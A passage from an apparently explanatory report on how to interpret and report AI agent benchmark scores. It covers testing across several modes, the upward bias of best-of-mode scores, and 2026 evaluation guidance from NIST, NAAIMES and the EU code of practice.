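| One agent is better than another on the same tasks and under the same conditions | No, if the claim is limited to those conditions. |
| An agent handles 90% of a company's refund cases correctly in the company's own system | No. |
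| A model's question scores are high enough to justify an expensive agent test | No, but the testers should check the prediction on recent models. |

Zhu and colleagues suggest asking four questions before reporting an agent score, which help identify the kind of claim the score supports. Testers should state whether they are evaluating a model or a complete system, which parts they fixed or varied, and whether the claim holds for one set of conditions or several. They should also list the other results they obtained under compatible conditions, including a score from another mode only if a comparison of the modes supports doing so.

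A model that fails a task in one mode may still succeed in another, and one success is enough to show that it has the capability. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore look at the best result across several modes, rather than an average or a linked score.

The highest score across several modes tends to overstate a model's true success rate. If the true rate is 50% in each of five modes, and the model is tested on 200 separate tasks in each, the highest of the five scores will be about 54% on average. Retesting the best mode on new tasks removes this bias.

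### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance covers parts of this problem. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft guide in January 2026 to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft addresses both language models and agents, and NIST accepted comments on it until the end of March. In a separate list of open problems, NIST asks whether current evaluations generalize to other domains and real-world settings.

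The most relevant advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures the construct, is conceptually related to the objective, or predicts an outcome of interest. For a direct measure, it advises them to consider whether the format of the items reflects the intended use. A chat test offered as a direct measure of an agent's safety would have trouble meeting that standard.

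NAAIMES also advises keeping the scoring criteria the same in every comparison but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but in a mode study the effect of unequal prompting could easily be mistaken for a mode effect. The guide focuses on automated question-and-answer tests and excludes agentic and propensity evaluations, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

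The guide also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that model evaluations have external validity, meaning that test results generalize to real-world conditions. This comes close to requiring a comparison when a developer uses chat results as evidence about agents. The developer could also meet the requirement by testing the agents directly, which would often be simpler.

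In August 2026, NIST proposed a framework for organizations that want to build their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it is an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored tests should fit each organization's needs better, but two organizations' tests could have no tasks in common. If the organizations want to compare scores, they could include a few shared tasks and run the same few models on both tests.
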